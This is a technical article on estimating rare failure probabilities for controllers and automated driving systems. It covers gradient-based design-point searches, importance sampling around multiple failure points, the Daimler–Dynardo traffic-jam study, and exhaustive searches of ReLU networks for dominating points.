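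Let sₜ be the state at time step t, such as positions and speeds, and x the uncertain inputs. A sensor model R turns the state into an observation, the controller π turns the observation into an action aₜ, and the dynamics f give the next state. A small change in sₜ affects the next state directly and also through the controller, so the matrix of slopes for one step, the Jacobian, is

Jₜ = ∂f/∂s + (∂f/∂a)(∂π/∂o)(∂R/∂s)

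The effect of the inputs builds up as

dsₜ₊₁/dx = Jₜ (dsₜ/dx) + ∂f/∂x

If G depends on the state at the final step T, repeated substitution gives

dG/dx = (∂G/∂s_T) × [J_T₋₁ ⋯ J₀ (ds₀/dx) + Σₖ J_T₋₁ ⋯ Jₖ₊₁ (∂f/∂x)ₖ]

where k runs from 0 to T − 1 and the last term has no J in front. Dawson and colleagues write out the same recursion for a system with a camera.

Computing derivatives during a simulation run can be much faster than estimating them with finite differences. In their simulated highway task, which has 20 uncertain inputs, a run takes 0.70 s without derivatives and 1.72 s with them, whereas finite differences would take 21 runs, or 14.7 s. In an intersection task with 30 inputs, a run with derivatives takes 6.65 s, compared with 69 s for finite differences. However, they had to write their own simulator and renderer because an off-the-shelf simulator like CARLA would not supply the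 derivatives their method needs.

The long products of J can make the gradient far too small or too large for HL-RF. Suppose a car-following controller removes 5% of any deviation from the desired gap every 0.05 s. Each J is then 0.95, and after 10 s the product is 0.95²⁰⁰, or 0.000035. If the deviation grew by 5% per step instead, the product would be about 17,000. HL-RF's first step from the origin has length |G|/|∇G|. With a margin of 25 m and the initial gap as the only input, with a standard deviation of 5 m, that step would be about 140,000 standard deviations in the first case and 0.0003 in the second.

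*Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) traces vanishing and exploding gradients to the eigenvalues of the Jacobians. If all the eigenvalues are below 1 in magnitude, the system is stable and the product of the Jacobians shrinks, but if some are above 1, the product can explode. In a linear system every Jacobian is the same matrix, so the behaviour depends only on that matrix, as *Parallel-in-Time Training of Recurrent Neural Networks for Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2026) shows. With a neural controller the Jacobians change along the run, and gradients can be usable in one encounter but not in another. *Gradient Flossing* (2023) connects the product's long-run growth rate to Lyapunov exponents, the standard measure of how fast nearby trajectories separate or converge. Positive exponents correspond to exploding gradients and negative ones to vanishing gradients.

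A vanishing gradient may be correct. If the controller has corrected the initial gap after 10 s, that gap has no influence on the final state. A failure measure that uses the most dangerous moment of the run instead of its end leaves fewer factors in the product. But taking a minimum over time creates kinks wherever the most dangerous moment switches from one part of the run to another. *A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (Dawson and Fan, 2023) replaces the minimum of the distances dₜ with a smooth version, −(1/b) log Σ exp(−b dₜ). With b = 100 and 1,000 time steps, as in one of the paper's tasks, the smooth version can be up to 0.07 too low. In the two-input braking example, an error of 7 cm would raise the failure probability by about 6%.

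Exploding gradients are harder to deal with. Metz and colleagues differentiated through a physics simulation of a walking robot. The objective was a smooth function of the controller's parameters over a few time steps, but it became extremely jagged over more steps. Averaging over random seeds smoothed the objective, but the variance of its gradient still grew exponentially with the length of the run. In such cases, estimates based only on function values can be more accurate than backpropagation. One of their examples of chaotic dynamics is contact between rigid bodies, which is another reason to end runs at the first collision in driving studies.

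Cameras add another problem, because the image changes abruptly when one object disappears behind another. On tasks with a camera, Dawson and colleagues found that an existing gradient-based method did no better than a gradient-free one, and they suggest that poor gradients from the renderer may be why.

### Why curvature needs separate treatment

An accurate gradient is enough for FORM, but SORM also needs second derivatives at the design point. The second-order correction can be large. For one smooth test function in Roudak and colleagues' comparison, the reliability indices correspond to failure probabilities of 0.0090 for FORM, 0.0022 for SORM and 0.0019 for Monte Carlo.

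With 12 inputs there are 78 different second derivatives, and finite differences need at least 91 runs to estimate them all. Noise also affects these estimates more than it affects first derivatives, because the formula divides by h² instead of h. In the braking example, with h = 0.5, an error of 1 cm in G can shift the second derivative with respect to speed by 0.16, which is more than its true size of 0.125.

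Many neural controllers have no useful second derivatives, even when derivatives are computed exactly, because they use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. A network of these units is piecewise linear, so its second derivative is zero within each piece and undefined at the kinks where pieces meet. When the second derivatives of G are calculated, the network's own term is therefore zero wherever it is defined, though the vehicle dynamics can still contribute curvature.

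The earlier boundary with β = 4 and κ = −0.2 bends towards the origin. Its failure probability is 7.1 × 10⁻⁵, and FORM gives 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. If many short flat pieces replace the smooth curve and the design point lies inside one of them, the failure probability hardly changes, but the curvature at the design point becomes zero. Breitung's correction factor is then 1, so SORM returns the FORM value, which is less than half the true probability. Second differences with a step long enough to cross several kinks would capture the bend, but this requires another choice of h. The mixed-integer search described later finds failure points of ReLU networks without using gradients.

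### Neural bridge sampling

Sinha and colleagues encountered the same problem when they tried to estimate failure probabilities by moving samples along the gradient towards failure. Moving the samples changes their density, and correcting for this involves the second derivatives of the failure measure.

They illustrate the difficulty with two standard normal inputs and the function f = −min(|x₁|, x₂), where a run fails if f ≤ −3. A failure therefore requires both |x₁| and x₂ to be at least 3, which has probability 3.6 × 10⁻⁶. Gradient descent squeezes the samples onto the two lines where x₂ = |x₁|, which changes their density. But f is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. The correction formula therefore gives no change in density, and an estimate based on it would be wrong.

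The function is just as troublesome for a design-point search. If HL-RF starts where x₂ is smaller than |x₁|, and the software takes the slope of |x₁| at zero to be 1, the search jumps to (0, 3), then to (3, 0), and keeps alternating between them without reaching the design point at (3, 3). Both points are safe, and both lie at distance 3 from the origin. A program that checked only whether β had settled would therefore stop and report Φ(−3), about 370 times the true probability. UQpy's defaults avoid this by also requiring the point and the gradient to settle. Even at the correct design point, with β = 4.24, FORM gives 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, three times the true probability, because the failure region there is a corner instead of a half-plane. Adding the mirror-image point at (−3, 3) raises the estimate to six times the true probability.

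Neural bridge sampling avoids second derivatives. It starts with draws from the real input distribution and penalises safe runs more heavily at each stage. Between stages it moves the samples by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats each sample as a particle and the gradient as a force. This motion preserves volume, so it needs no correction for density. The method estimates the fraction of probability that remains from each stage to the next and multiplies these fractions. In a step called warping, a neural network reshapes the space at each stage so that successive distributions overlap more.

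Ivanov and colleagues had formally verified a small neural controller for MountainCar, a standard control task in which a car has to climb a hill. They proved that the controller would earn a reward above 90 from any starting position in a given range with zero initial velocity. Sinha and colleagues added a small random initial velocity, which the proof did not cover. Using 50 million crude Monte Carlo runs, they estimated that the controller then missed the reward target with a probability of 1.6 × 10⁻⁵.

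They compared their method, with and without warping, with crude Monte Carlo and with adaptive multilevel splitting, a gradient-free method similar to subset simulation. On each task, all methods had the same budget, which ranged from 71,000 to 111,000 runs across tasks. The table gives the square roots of the relative mean-square errors they reported over ten trials. For the two racing agents, these errors reflect only the scatter between trials.

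| Task | Failure probability | Crude Monte Carlo | Splitting, no gradients | Gradients | Gradients and warping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-input function | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 109% | 13% | 23% | 7% |
| MountainCar | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 62% | 31% |
| Rocket landing, design 1 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105% | 18% | 11% | 10% |
| Rocket landing, design 2 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 29% | 12% | 18% | 9% |
| Racing, AttentionAgent | about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 104% | 101% | 95% | 48% |
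| Racing, WorldModel | about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 90% | 89% | 35% |

Gradients without warping beat splitting on four tasks and did worse on two, and the difference was slight on the racing tasks. Warping improved every result. However, ten trials are too few to rank methods with similar errors. On MountainCar, for example, crude Monte Carlo with 101,000 runs should have a relative error of 79%, but the observed error was 49%. Sinha and colleagues conclude that splitting and the unwarped method both did worse than crude Monte Carlo there, but both did slightly better than the theoretical 79%. On most tasks, the advantage of the full method, with warping, is large enough to hold despite this uncertainty.

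Neural bridge sampling estimates a failure probability by sampling, without searching for a design point or computing β or a FORM or SORM estimate. Its accuracy is therefore not evidence of how accurate FORM or SORM would be.

### Sampling failures with and without gradients

Dawson and Fan provide a cleaner test of what gradients add. They compare two samplers that randomly change the inputs and accept or reject each change according to how likely and how severe the resulting failure is. One sampler also shifts each proposed change along the gradient, so the two are identical when the gradient is zero.

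Their tasks included drone formations, robots searching for other robots, power grids and a ground-collision avoidance system for an F-16, with a neural network assisting its controller. The method alternates between finding failures and adjusting the design to prevent them. Gradients cut the number of iterations by up to half and helped more on problems with more inputs. But computing them typically made each run two to three times slower, so halving the iterations may save no time. They describe the two samplers inconsistently on drone formations, as both similar and clearly different.

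They also prove that the gradient-based sampler converges in a number of steps that grows roughly with the square of the number of inputs. The proof assumes that the slope of the failure measure changes slowly compared with the slope of the log input density. For standard normal inputs, this assumption means the distribution being sampled has a single peak. The guarantee therefore excludes systems with several separate kinds of failure, for which a single design point is not enough.

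RADIUM extends the comparison to controllers that use camera images, including neural networks that drive on a simulated highway and through an intersection. Gradient-based methods produced designs that failed less often when the controllers did not use cameras. With cameras, both versions of RADIUM achieved low failure rates, and the gradient-based one was better only on some tasks. Dawson and colleagues credit RADIUM's accept-or-reject step, which can discard large moves caused by bad gradients. HL-RF has no such step, so it would make those moves.

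Neither Dawson and Fan nor RADIUM computes a FORM estimate. Their samplers produce examples of failures, weighted towards likely and severe ones, but do not estimate failure probabilities. To estimate the failure rate of a highway controller that they transferred to a one-tenth-scale car, Dawson and colleagues drew 1,000 cases from the input distribution and counted the failures. The original controller failed in 4.4% of the cases and the repaired one in 0.6%. In 20 trials on the physical car, the original failed five times and the repaired one once. Crude Monte Carlo can easily estimate failure rates this high, so the experiment does not test gradients at the lower probabilities for which engineers use design points.

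## The Daimler and Dynardo study of a traffic-jam scenario

Maximilian Rasch and Paul Tobe Ubben of the carmaker Daimler, with Thomas Most, Veit Bayer and Roland Niemeier of the software company Dynardo, used design points to estimate how often a rare failure occurs in a driving simulation. The failure is a driver assistance system coming dangerously close to the end of a traffic jam. Most presented the approach in *Safety Assessment and Uncertainty Quantification of Automated Driver Assistance Systems* (2019) at an engineering congress in Quebec. SimuTech Group's *Safety Assessment of Automated Driver Assistance Systems*, a 2021 case study by the same five engineers, describes the set-up and the tests.

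### Real control code in a simulated jam

The study uses software-in-the-loop simulation, which runs the actual code of the car's control unit in a virtual environment that supplies all the inputs it would receive on the road. Sensor models detect the other vehicles, and simulated signals replace those from the car's other control units. The code sends its commands to a vehicle model, which moves the simulated car and so changes what the sensor models detect next.

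In the scenario, the car follows another vehicle on a motorway towards the back of a traffic jam. The lead vehicle then changes lane, and the car has to detect the last vehicle in the jam and brake in time. Nine inputs vary continuously, including the speeds of the lead vehicle and the jam, the moment at which the lead vehicle pulls out, how hard it brakes, and how far it and the jam are offset within their lanes. Three inputs are discrete: the number of lanes, the class of the lead vehicle and the direction in which it pulls out. The general method takes its input distributions from measured data and from the database of PEGASUS, a joint project on testing driver assistance systems. The scenario covers only the road layout and the moving objects, so the weather does not vary.

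The limit-state function is the time-to-collision minus a chosen limit, and the engineers repeated the analysis for several limits. A failure therefore means that the time-to-collision fell below the limit, whether or not a crash followed. In the braking example, a limit of 0.5 s corresponds to stopping with 1 m to spare, and violating this limit is 2.4 times as likely as a collision.

### Why a wet road has its own design point

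The three discrete inputs cause a problem that can be shown with the braking example. Suppose that 1% of encounters happen on a wet road, where the car brakes at only 5 m/s². On the wet road, the car needs 40 m to stop instead of 25 m, and the average distance to spare falls from 25 m to 10 m.

| Road | Share of encounters | β on this road | Crash probability on this road | Contribution to the total |
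|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 99% | 4.64 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Wet | 1% | 1.86 | 3.2 × 10⁻² | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ |

The total is about 3.2 × 10⁻⁴, some 185 times the probability for a dry road.

The percentile mapping represents the road surface in standard normal space with a third variable, u₃. The road is wet when u₃ exceeds 2.33, the 99th percentile, and dry otherwise. A search from the origin starts on a dry road, and a small change in u₃ leaves it dry. The slope in the u₃ direction is therefore zero, and the search never moves that way. It converges on the dry design point at β = 4.64 without any warning and misses 99.5% of the risk.

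The failure boundary now has two parts, one for dry road and one for wet, joined by a step at u₃ = 2.33. Each part has its own point closest to the origin. The dry-road point is (−4.31, 1.72, 0). The wet-road point, (−1.72, 0.69, 2.33), is the true design point because it is closer to the origin, at a distance of only 2.98. It corresponds to a gap of 51.4 m and a reaction time of 0.57 s.

FORM gives a poor estimate even at this point. A flat surface at a distance of 2.98 implies a failure probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻³, which is 4.6 times too high. The failure region there is a corner, because two things have to happen together: the road must be wet and the distance to spare must run out. Treating each discrete value separately, as in the table, avoids the error:

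p = Σ P(c) × P(failure given c)

where c runs over the combinations of discrete values. FORM can then estimate each conditional probability from the continuous inputs alone.

Rasch and colleagues also found that discrete inputs put jumps into the limit-state function in standard normal space, even when the function itself is continuous. The jumps create several design points, so sampling from a single normal density took more runs to reach a similar accuracy.

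In the wet-road example, sampling around the dry design point alone would need about 900,000 runs to reach a 10% error, compared with 314,000 for crude Monte Carlo. Only 1% of the draws have a wet road, and most of those lie so far beyond the wet boundary that they carry almost no weight. A batch of 530 runs, which is enough on a dry road, would usually give an estimate far below the true probability.

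### Searching from many starting points

Separate design points can also arise without discrete inputs, for instance when a car can fail by braking too late or by steering into another lane. *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition* explains that a search from a single starting point can end at the wrong design point, because it relies on the limit-state function decreasing towards the most central failure point.

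The usual remedy is to search repeatedly. In 1998, Armen Der Kiureghian and Taleen Dakessian proposed artificially raising the limit-state function around each design point already found, so that the next search has to go elsewhere. Rasch and colleagues extended their algorithm with a rule for choosing where each search starts:

1. The user supplies starting points, or the program draws an initial batch of samples.
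2. The program picks a starting point by a density criterion that takes the earlier searches into account.
3. It fixes the discrete inputs at one combination of values. A gradient-based optimiser then varies only the continuous inputs to find the nearest point where the system turns from safe to unsafe.
4. It repeats the search from other starting points and with other discrete combinations.

The third step solves the wet-road problem. With the road fixed as wet, the search varies only the gap and the reaction time, and it reaches the wet boundary in one step. The drawback is that the number of combinations multiplies. Three possible lane counts, two vehicle classes and two directions would give 12 combinations to search, each possibly with several design points.

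For the 0.5-second limit, the searches found 20 failure points with different reliability indices. Time-to-collision rose or fell almost steadily with each input, and the speeds of the lead vehicle and the jam affected it most. Rasch and colleagues therefore expected the separate failure regions to come mainly from the discrete inputs.

These searches ran on a surrogate, which the engineers fitted to 1,000 simulator runs and then refined with further samples in the relevant regions. Finite differences over nine continuous inputs would take 10 runs per step on the simulator itself, so twenty searches of five steps each would take 1,000 runs, even if every search found a new point.

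Rasch and colleagues write that a given number of searches can assure that the important failure regions are found. The case study does not prove this. If 5% of random starting points lead to a region, 60 independent searches still have about a 5% chance of missing it. Spreading out the starting points should lower that chance, but nobody knows in advance what share of them will lead to a given region. A narrow region may account for much of the risk even if far fewer searches reach it.

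### Sampling around all the points at once

The engineers used the 20 failure points as centres for importance sampling instead of converting their reliability indices into a failure probability. They call the method multi-modal ISPUD (importance sampling using design points). Each draw comes from one of several normal densities, each centred on a different failure point and with the same unit spread as the original inputs in standard normal space.

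Let dⱼ be the centres, βⱼ their distances from the origin and πⱼ the share of draws assigned to each. The estimate from N draws is

p̂ = (1/N) × Σₖ I(uₖ) / [Σⱼ πⱼ exp(uₖ · dⱼ − βⱼ²/2)]

where I(uₖ) is again 1 for a failing run and 0 for a safe one. The sum in the denominator compares the density of the whole mixture with the real density. It includes every centre, not only the one that produced the draw, so overlapping centres do not count a failure twice. With a single centre, the formula reduces to the one given earlier for sampling around one design point.

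Sampling around two equally weighted centres, one for each road surface, needs roughly 2,200 runs for a 10% error in the wet-road example. Crude Monte Carlo and sampling around the dry point alone each need more than a hundred times as many.

Unnecessary sampling centres increase the number of runs needed. If 20 centres shared the draws equally and only one of them mattered, estimating the case of the braking car on a dry road could take about 12,000 runs instead of 530. Giving the centres at more likely points a larger share of the draws would reduce the excess.

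The program samples until the estimated error reaches a required level, which was 10% in the test with misplaced centres. On the real simulator, the method took 5,000 runs, plus the 1,000 for the surrogate. Crude Monte Carlo would reach a 10% error with the same 6,000 runs if the failure probability were about 1.7%, so the method saves runs only when failures are rarer than that.

### How far the tests support the method

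The engineers compared multi-modal ISPUD with crude Monte Carlo and with another method, adaptive importance sampling.

| Test | What the methods sampled | Comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several time-to-collision limits | Surrogate | Crude Monte Carlo and adaptive importance sampling | Excellent agreement; ISPUD was the most efficient |
| One limit | Simulator with real control code | Adaptive importance sampling only | Very good agreement; ISPUD needed fewer runs |
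| 0.5-second limit, centres deliberately misplaced | Surrogate | ISPUD with the original centres | Estimates stayed quite accurate; the number of runs changed |

The agreement with crude Monte Carlo is strong evidence that the search and the sampling work on a fitted function with 12 inputs, three of them discrete. It provides little information about the simulator, because all the methods in that test sampled the same surrogate, which had a large error. The failure probability was much higher on the simulator itself, and Rasch and colleagues concluded that they should always sample the simulator directly.

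They do not explain the discrepancy, but small errors in a surrogate can greatly change the estimate of a low failure probability. If a surrogate of the braking car overestimated the distance to spare by 3 m near the design point, about an eighth of the average distance to spare, the estimated failure probability would be 17 times lower. A surrogate can also miss a narrow failure region if few or none of its training runs fall within it.

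Crude Monte Carlo would have taken too many runs on the simulator, so the only check there was adaptive importance sampling. This method draws a batch of samples, adjusts its sampling density to fit the failures and repeats. A normal density has 90 parameters to estimate with 12 inputs (12 means and 78 variances and covariances) and 230 with 20 inputs. Rasch and colleagues recommend the method only for up to about 20 inputs and state that it can analyse only one dominant failure region.

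The agreement on the simulator is still some evidence for the results. Adaptive importance sampling locates the failures without using the centres taken from the surrogate, so it would probably have exposed a gross error in them. The nearly steady response to the inputs also makes it plausible that most failures lay in one broad direction. But a method limited to one dominant failure region is a weak check on whether another method has found every region, and both could have missed the same one.

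For the test with misplaced centres, the engineers returned to the surrogate. They changed the time-to-collision limit during the search but kept the original 0.5 s limit for the sampling, which moved the centres either into the failure region or back into the safe region. When the centres were in the failure region, more of the draws failed and the method needed fewer runs to reach 10% than it did with correctly placed centres, while centres in the safe region increased the number of runs needed.

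Moving a centre deeper into the failure region can increase the number of runs required. For the braking car on a dry road, a centre exactly on the boundary requires about 530 runs, compared with about 1,050 for a centre one standard deviation into the safe region and about 830 for one the same distance into the failure region. In the last case, 84% of the draws fail, but their weights are so uneven that the estimate is noisier than with a centre on the boundary.

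More importantly, the test shifted centres but did not remove any. Removing the wet centre from the wet-road example raises the number of runs needed from about 2,200 to 900,000. The 10% stopping rule would not reliably reveal the missing centre, because the standard error can look acceptable even when the draws miss a whole failure region.

For the real simulator, the surrogate gave too low a failure probability, which suggests that its failure boundary lay too far from the origin. Centres on that boundary would then lie inside the simulator's failure region, where misplaced centres did no harm in the test. But any failure region absent from the surrogate would have no centre.

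Rasch and colleagues considered importance sampling more accurate than calculating a probability from β and used it instead, so none of the tests measures the accuracy of FORM.

Dynardo also had a commercial interest in the outcome. It developed optiSLang, the software that provides these methods, and the case study cites the optiSLang documentation. According to Bauhaus-Universität Weimar's *Dr.-Ing. habil. Thomas Most*, Most worked at Dynardo from 2010 and at its successor, Ansys Dynardo, from 2019. Ansys also publishes the case study on its website. The engineers did report the surrogate's failure, though this was unlikely to help sell optiSLang, which also builds surrogates.

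### From the study to Mercedes-Benz's validation

Most, Rasch and colleagues (2023) presented the work at a civil engineering conference in Dublin, in *Application of structural reliability methods for the safety assessment of autonomous vehicles*. The abstract largely repeats that of 2019 but adds a passage on multiple failure regions. Because each scenario can have several failure modes, the team substantially extended existing procedures for finding the most probable failure regions. The same group, including Bayer, also published a journal article in 2023 on multimodal importance sampling for driver assistance systems. Most's listed publications for 2024 and 2025 are on other subjects, such as vibration dampers and material models.

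Ansys has since made larger claims for the approach. It says that Mercedes-Benz needs one-thousandth as many concrete scenarios as with crude Monte Carlo, cuts the time required by 90%, and can determine probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹. It also describes the method as one of the validation pillars for certifying Mercedes-Benz's Level 3 system.

The first two figures do not match if computing time is proportional to the number of runs, because a thousandfold reduction in runs would save 99.9% of the time. They may measure different things, such as simulation alone and the whole workflow. A probability of 10⁻⁹ is impossible to check directly, since crude Monte Carlo would need 100 billion runs for a 10% error. Confidence in such a figure depends on tests at higher probabilities and on the assumption that the analysis has missed no failure region.

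According to Ansys, the workflow for the Level 3 system adds a first step in which engineers use surrogates, including neural networks, to reduce the inputs to those critical for safety. They then estimate the failure probability for each scenario with importance sampling or a similar method.

This reduction can remove the wrong input if engineers rank the inputs by their effect on ordinary runs. In the wet-road example, the gap accounts for 80% of the variance of the distance to spare, the reaction time for 13% and the road surface for 7%. An engineer who kept only the two inputs with the largest shares would drop the road surface, which is involved in 99.5% of the crashes. The road surface would come first in a ranking based on failing runs, like the one Sharp calculated.

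Ansys's driving products still include reliability analysis. In December 2023, Ansys launched AVxcelerate Autonomy, developed with BMW, and advertised a 100,000-fold reduction in cost and time to compliance (Ansys, 2023). A 2025 Ansys brochure lists reliability analysis and estimating failure probabilities among the product's functions. Ansys does not say in the press release or the brochure how much of this depends on design points.

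### Other driving studies that search before sampling

Separate research on automated vehicles arrived at a similar method through the theory of rare events. *An Accelerated Testing Approach for Automated Vehicles with Background Traffic* (2017) explores the set of inputs that lead to a crash, then constructs a density for importance sampling. It models the surrounding traffic with a mixture of normal distributions, so that inputs such as speeds and distances can depend on each other.

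The exploration relies on monotonicity to stay manageable, meaning that changing an input in one direction always makes the situation worse. In the braking example, if the car crashes with a gap of 40 m and a reaction time of 0.8 s, it also crashes with any shorter gap or slower reaction, so one run determines the outcome for a whole region of inputs. The jam scenario was almost monotonic, but a controller that switches from braking to steering at some threshold may not be.

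*Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes the general version, which centres a mixture on the most likely dangerous scenarios and chooses enough of them to cover all the dangerous regions. The rare-event literature calls these scenarios dominating points. According to the paper, earlier researchers extended the approach to car-following, where the situation develops over time, and others adapted it to black-box systems, for which it gives an upper bound on the failure probability instead of an estimate.

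Several later studies estimate the failure probability of driving scenarios without using design points. In his 2022 doctoral thesis with Daimler Truck, *Measurable Safety of Automated Driving Functions in Commercial Motor Vehicles*, Elgharbawy grouped recorded driving events into logical scenarios and used the groups to obtain the probability of each scenario and the distributions of its parameters. He then used crude Monte Carlo and adaptive importance sampling to estimate how often each scenario ends in a safety violation.

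Gyllenhammar and colleagues used subset simulation in their 2025 study. They developed a new method partly because importance sampling and ordinary subset simulation give an estimate for only one specific kind of failure, such as a collision. The same limitation applies to the jam study, where moving the time-to-collision limit from 0.5 s to 1 s moves the failure boundary and the design points.

Henning-Günther, Grujic and colleagues (2025) at the German Aerospace Center also searched first and sampled afterwards in *Verifying Safety of Safety-Critical Systems With Rare Events via Optimistic Optimization*. Their algorithm divides the input space into cells, runs the simulation in promising ones and splits those further, so the cells are finest where the runs are most critical. The cells then define a mixture distribution for importance sampling. The search needs no gradients and only minimal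 assumptions about smoothness. On a braking scenario in the driving simulator SILAB, the method took significantly less effort than crude Monte Carlo.

The Daimler and Dynardo search looks for the most critical runs, whereas a design-point search looks for the most probable failing runs. In the braking example, the most critical run combines the shortest possible gap with the slowest possible reaction, which is so improbable that it contributes almost nothing to the risk. The sampling density therefore has to reintroduce the input probabilities.

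Henning-Günther and colleagues write that they know of no earlier approach that runs an optimiser first and then builds the sampling density from the resulting cells or sampled points. Rasch and colleagues used the same sequence in 2019, but built their density from the end points of the searches.

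## Searching a neural network for all its failure points

Rasch and colleagues searched for failure points from many starting points, but their method could not show that they had found them all. An exhaustive search is possible when the failure region is defined by a neural network made of ReLU units, because such a network consists of linear pieces that an optimiser can search systematically. The network can be the system under test, such as a classifier, or a model fitted to a driving simulator.

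### When a set of failure points is complete

Take a failing point a in standard normal space and draw a flat surface through it, at right angles to the line from the origin. FORM uses this surface at the design point. Everything on or beyond it forms a half-space:

H(a) = {u : a · (u − a) ≥ 0}

A set of failing points is a set of dominating points if every failing input lies in the half-space H(a) of at least one point a in the set, and removing any point from the set would leave some failing input uncovered. Each dominating point a is the most likely failure in H(a), because no point in H(a) is closer to the origin than a.

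The design point always belongs to the set, because no other failing point's half-space contains it. If the failure region is convex, the design point is the only dominating point.

Local design points may not form a complete set. Suppose a system with two inputs fails if u₁ ≥ 4 or 0.8u₁ + 0.6u₂ ≥ 5.2. The only local design point is (4, 0). Its half-space, u₁ ≥ 4, misses failing inputs such as (3, 5), so a complete set needs a second point, such as the corner (4, 3.33) where the two boundaries meet. A search for local minima would not stop at this corner, because moving down the line u₁ = 4 leads closer to the origin. A local design point can also be unnecessary. If there are two separate failure regions, one touching (4, 0) and the other entirely beyond u₁ = 4, the half-space of (4, 0) already covers both.

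A complete set turns FORM into a bound. The half-spaces cover all failures, and half-space j has probability Φ(−βⱼ), where βⱼ is the distance of its dominating point from the origin. Therefore

p ≤ Φ(−β₁) + Φ(−β₂) + … + Φ(−βᵣ)

The FORM estimate is the first term of the sum, and by itself it can be too low, as it was for the boundary with κ = −0.2. The full sum is never too low, but it can be far too high when there are many points or when failures fill only part of each half-space, as with the two-corner function of Sinha and colleagues.

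### How a missing point goes unnoticed

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, proved a theorem about importance sampling when the analyst has overlooked a dominating point. Their system has one standard normal input X and fails if X ≥ γ or X ≤ −kγ, where k lies between 0 and 3. The analyst knows only about γ and draws X for every run from a normal distribution centred there.

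With γ = 4 and k = 0.75, the system fails above 4 or below −3. The probability of failure is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ above 4 and 1.35 × 10⁻³ below −3, so the true total is about 1.4 × 10⁻³. A sample from a distribution centred at 4 falls below −3 about once in 800 billion draws.

| | Sampling around 4 only | Sampling around 4 and −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical estimate from 10,000 runs | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.4 × 10⁻³ |
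| Relative error calculated from the sample | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| Runs actually needed for a 10% error | 390 trillion | 740 |

The first column misses 98% of the failures, yet its error estimate looks slightly better than the second column's. Crude Monte Carlo, with about 72,000 runs, would do far better than the first column.

The estimator in the first column is unbiased only because of outliers too rare to appear in practice. A failing run at −3 has a weight of e²⁰, or about 485 million. If one such run turned up among 10,000, the estimated probability would jump to about 49,000.

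The theorem states that the true relative error grows exponentially with γ. If the sample size grows only polynomially in γ, however, the estimate settles near the probability of X ≥ γ, and the sample gives little sign of the error. In *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) sharpened this second result. They showed that the average squared contribution of a run, divided by the square of the average contribution, almost always stays below a bound that grows only in proportion to γ. At γ = 4 this ratio is about 5.5, the same as a correct sampler would give if there were no failures below −3.

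A missed point does not always matter in practice. With k = 1.25, the second region starts at −5 and contains only 0.9% of the failures. The true variance is still very large, but nearly every estimate is close to the correct value. A missed point is dangerous when it is about as close to the origin as the known ones, or closer.

A complete set of centres prevents the explosion by capping the weights. If r centres share the draws equally, a failing run in H(aⱼ) has a weight of at most r × exp(−βⱼ²/2). For the centres 4 and −3, the highest possible weight is 0.022.

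### Cutting away one half-space at a time

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, described an algorithm that finds a complete set:

1. Find the failing input closest to the origin. This is the design point a₁.
2. Remove its half-space by adding the constraint a₁ · (u − a₁) < 0.
3. Find the closest failing input among those that remain, and remove its half-space too.
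4. Repeat until no failing input remains.

The search can also use the original units. For normally distributed inputs with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, it minimises (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ), which equals the squared distance from the origin in standard normal space.

Each round searches a smaller region, so the search finds the points in order of increasing distance. None of the points is redundant, because the cuts keep each new point out of the earlier half-spaces and the new half-spaces lie too far out to contain the earlier points.

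On the two-corner function, HL-RF can alternate forever between two safe points. The cutting search first returns (3, 3) and removes all inputs with u₁ + u₂ ≥ 6. It then returns (−3, 3), removes all inputs with −u₁ + u₂ ≥ 6, and stops because no failures remain. The two points are equally far from the origin, so the search may find them in the opposite order. Sampling around both points takes about 1,800 runs to reach a 10% error, compared with 27 million for crude Monte Carlo.

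The algorithm depends on finding the closest failing input with certainty, and this is where the ReLU structure helps. A ReLU unit computes y = max(x, 0). If x always lies between a negative lower bound m and a positive upper bound M, four linear constraints and one binary variable z reproduce the unit exactly:

y ≥ x, y ≥ 0, y ≤ x − m(1 − z), y ≤ Mz, z ∈ {0, 1}

With z = 1, the first and third constraints force y = x, and the second allows this only if x is not negative. With z = 0, the second and fourth force y = 0, and the first allows this only if x is not positive. For x = −2, z = 1 would require y to be at most −2 and at least 0, so z must be 0. The bounds must be wide enough, because if x can exceed M, the constraints rule out inputs that the real network accepts, and the search can miss a failure point.

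The connections between units are already linear, as are convolution, average pooling and normalisation layers, so the whole network can be written as linear constraints with one binary variable per ReLU unit. Once every binary variable is fixed, the network is a single linear function, and finding the nearest failing input is an easy convex problem. A network with 200 units has 2²⁰⁰ combinations of values, but a solver can discard large groups of them by proving that none contains a failing input closer than the best found so far. When the solver finishes, it has proved that no closer failing input exists, which a gradient search cannot do.

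Bai and colleagues gave similar constraints for max pooling and for random forests, which average the outputs of many decision trees. A classifier fails when some wrong class scores at least as high as the right one, and linear constraints can express this too.

### What the efficiency theorem promises

The search comes with a theorem about the sampling that follows it. The theorem assumes normally distributed inputs and a piecewise linear model with finitely many pieces. Failure means that the model's output reaches a threshold γ, and the probability of failure must be positive however high γ is.

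Under these assumptions, the failure probability falls exponentially as γ rises, and so the cost of crude Monte Carlo rises exponentially. If the draws come in equal shares from around all the dominating points, the number of runs needed for a given relative error grows at most polynomially. Bai and colleagues call this property asymptotic optimality. In symbols, if Z is the contribution of one run to the estimate,

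log E[Z²] / log E[Z] → 2

For crude Monte Carlo the ratio is 1, and no unbiased method can exceed 2 in the limit.

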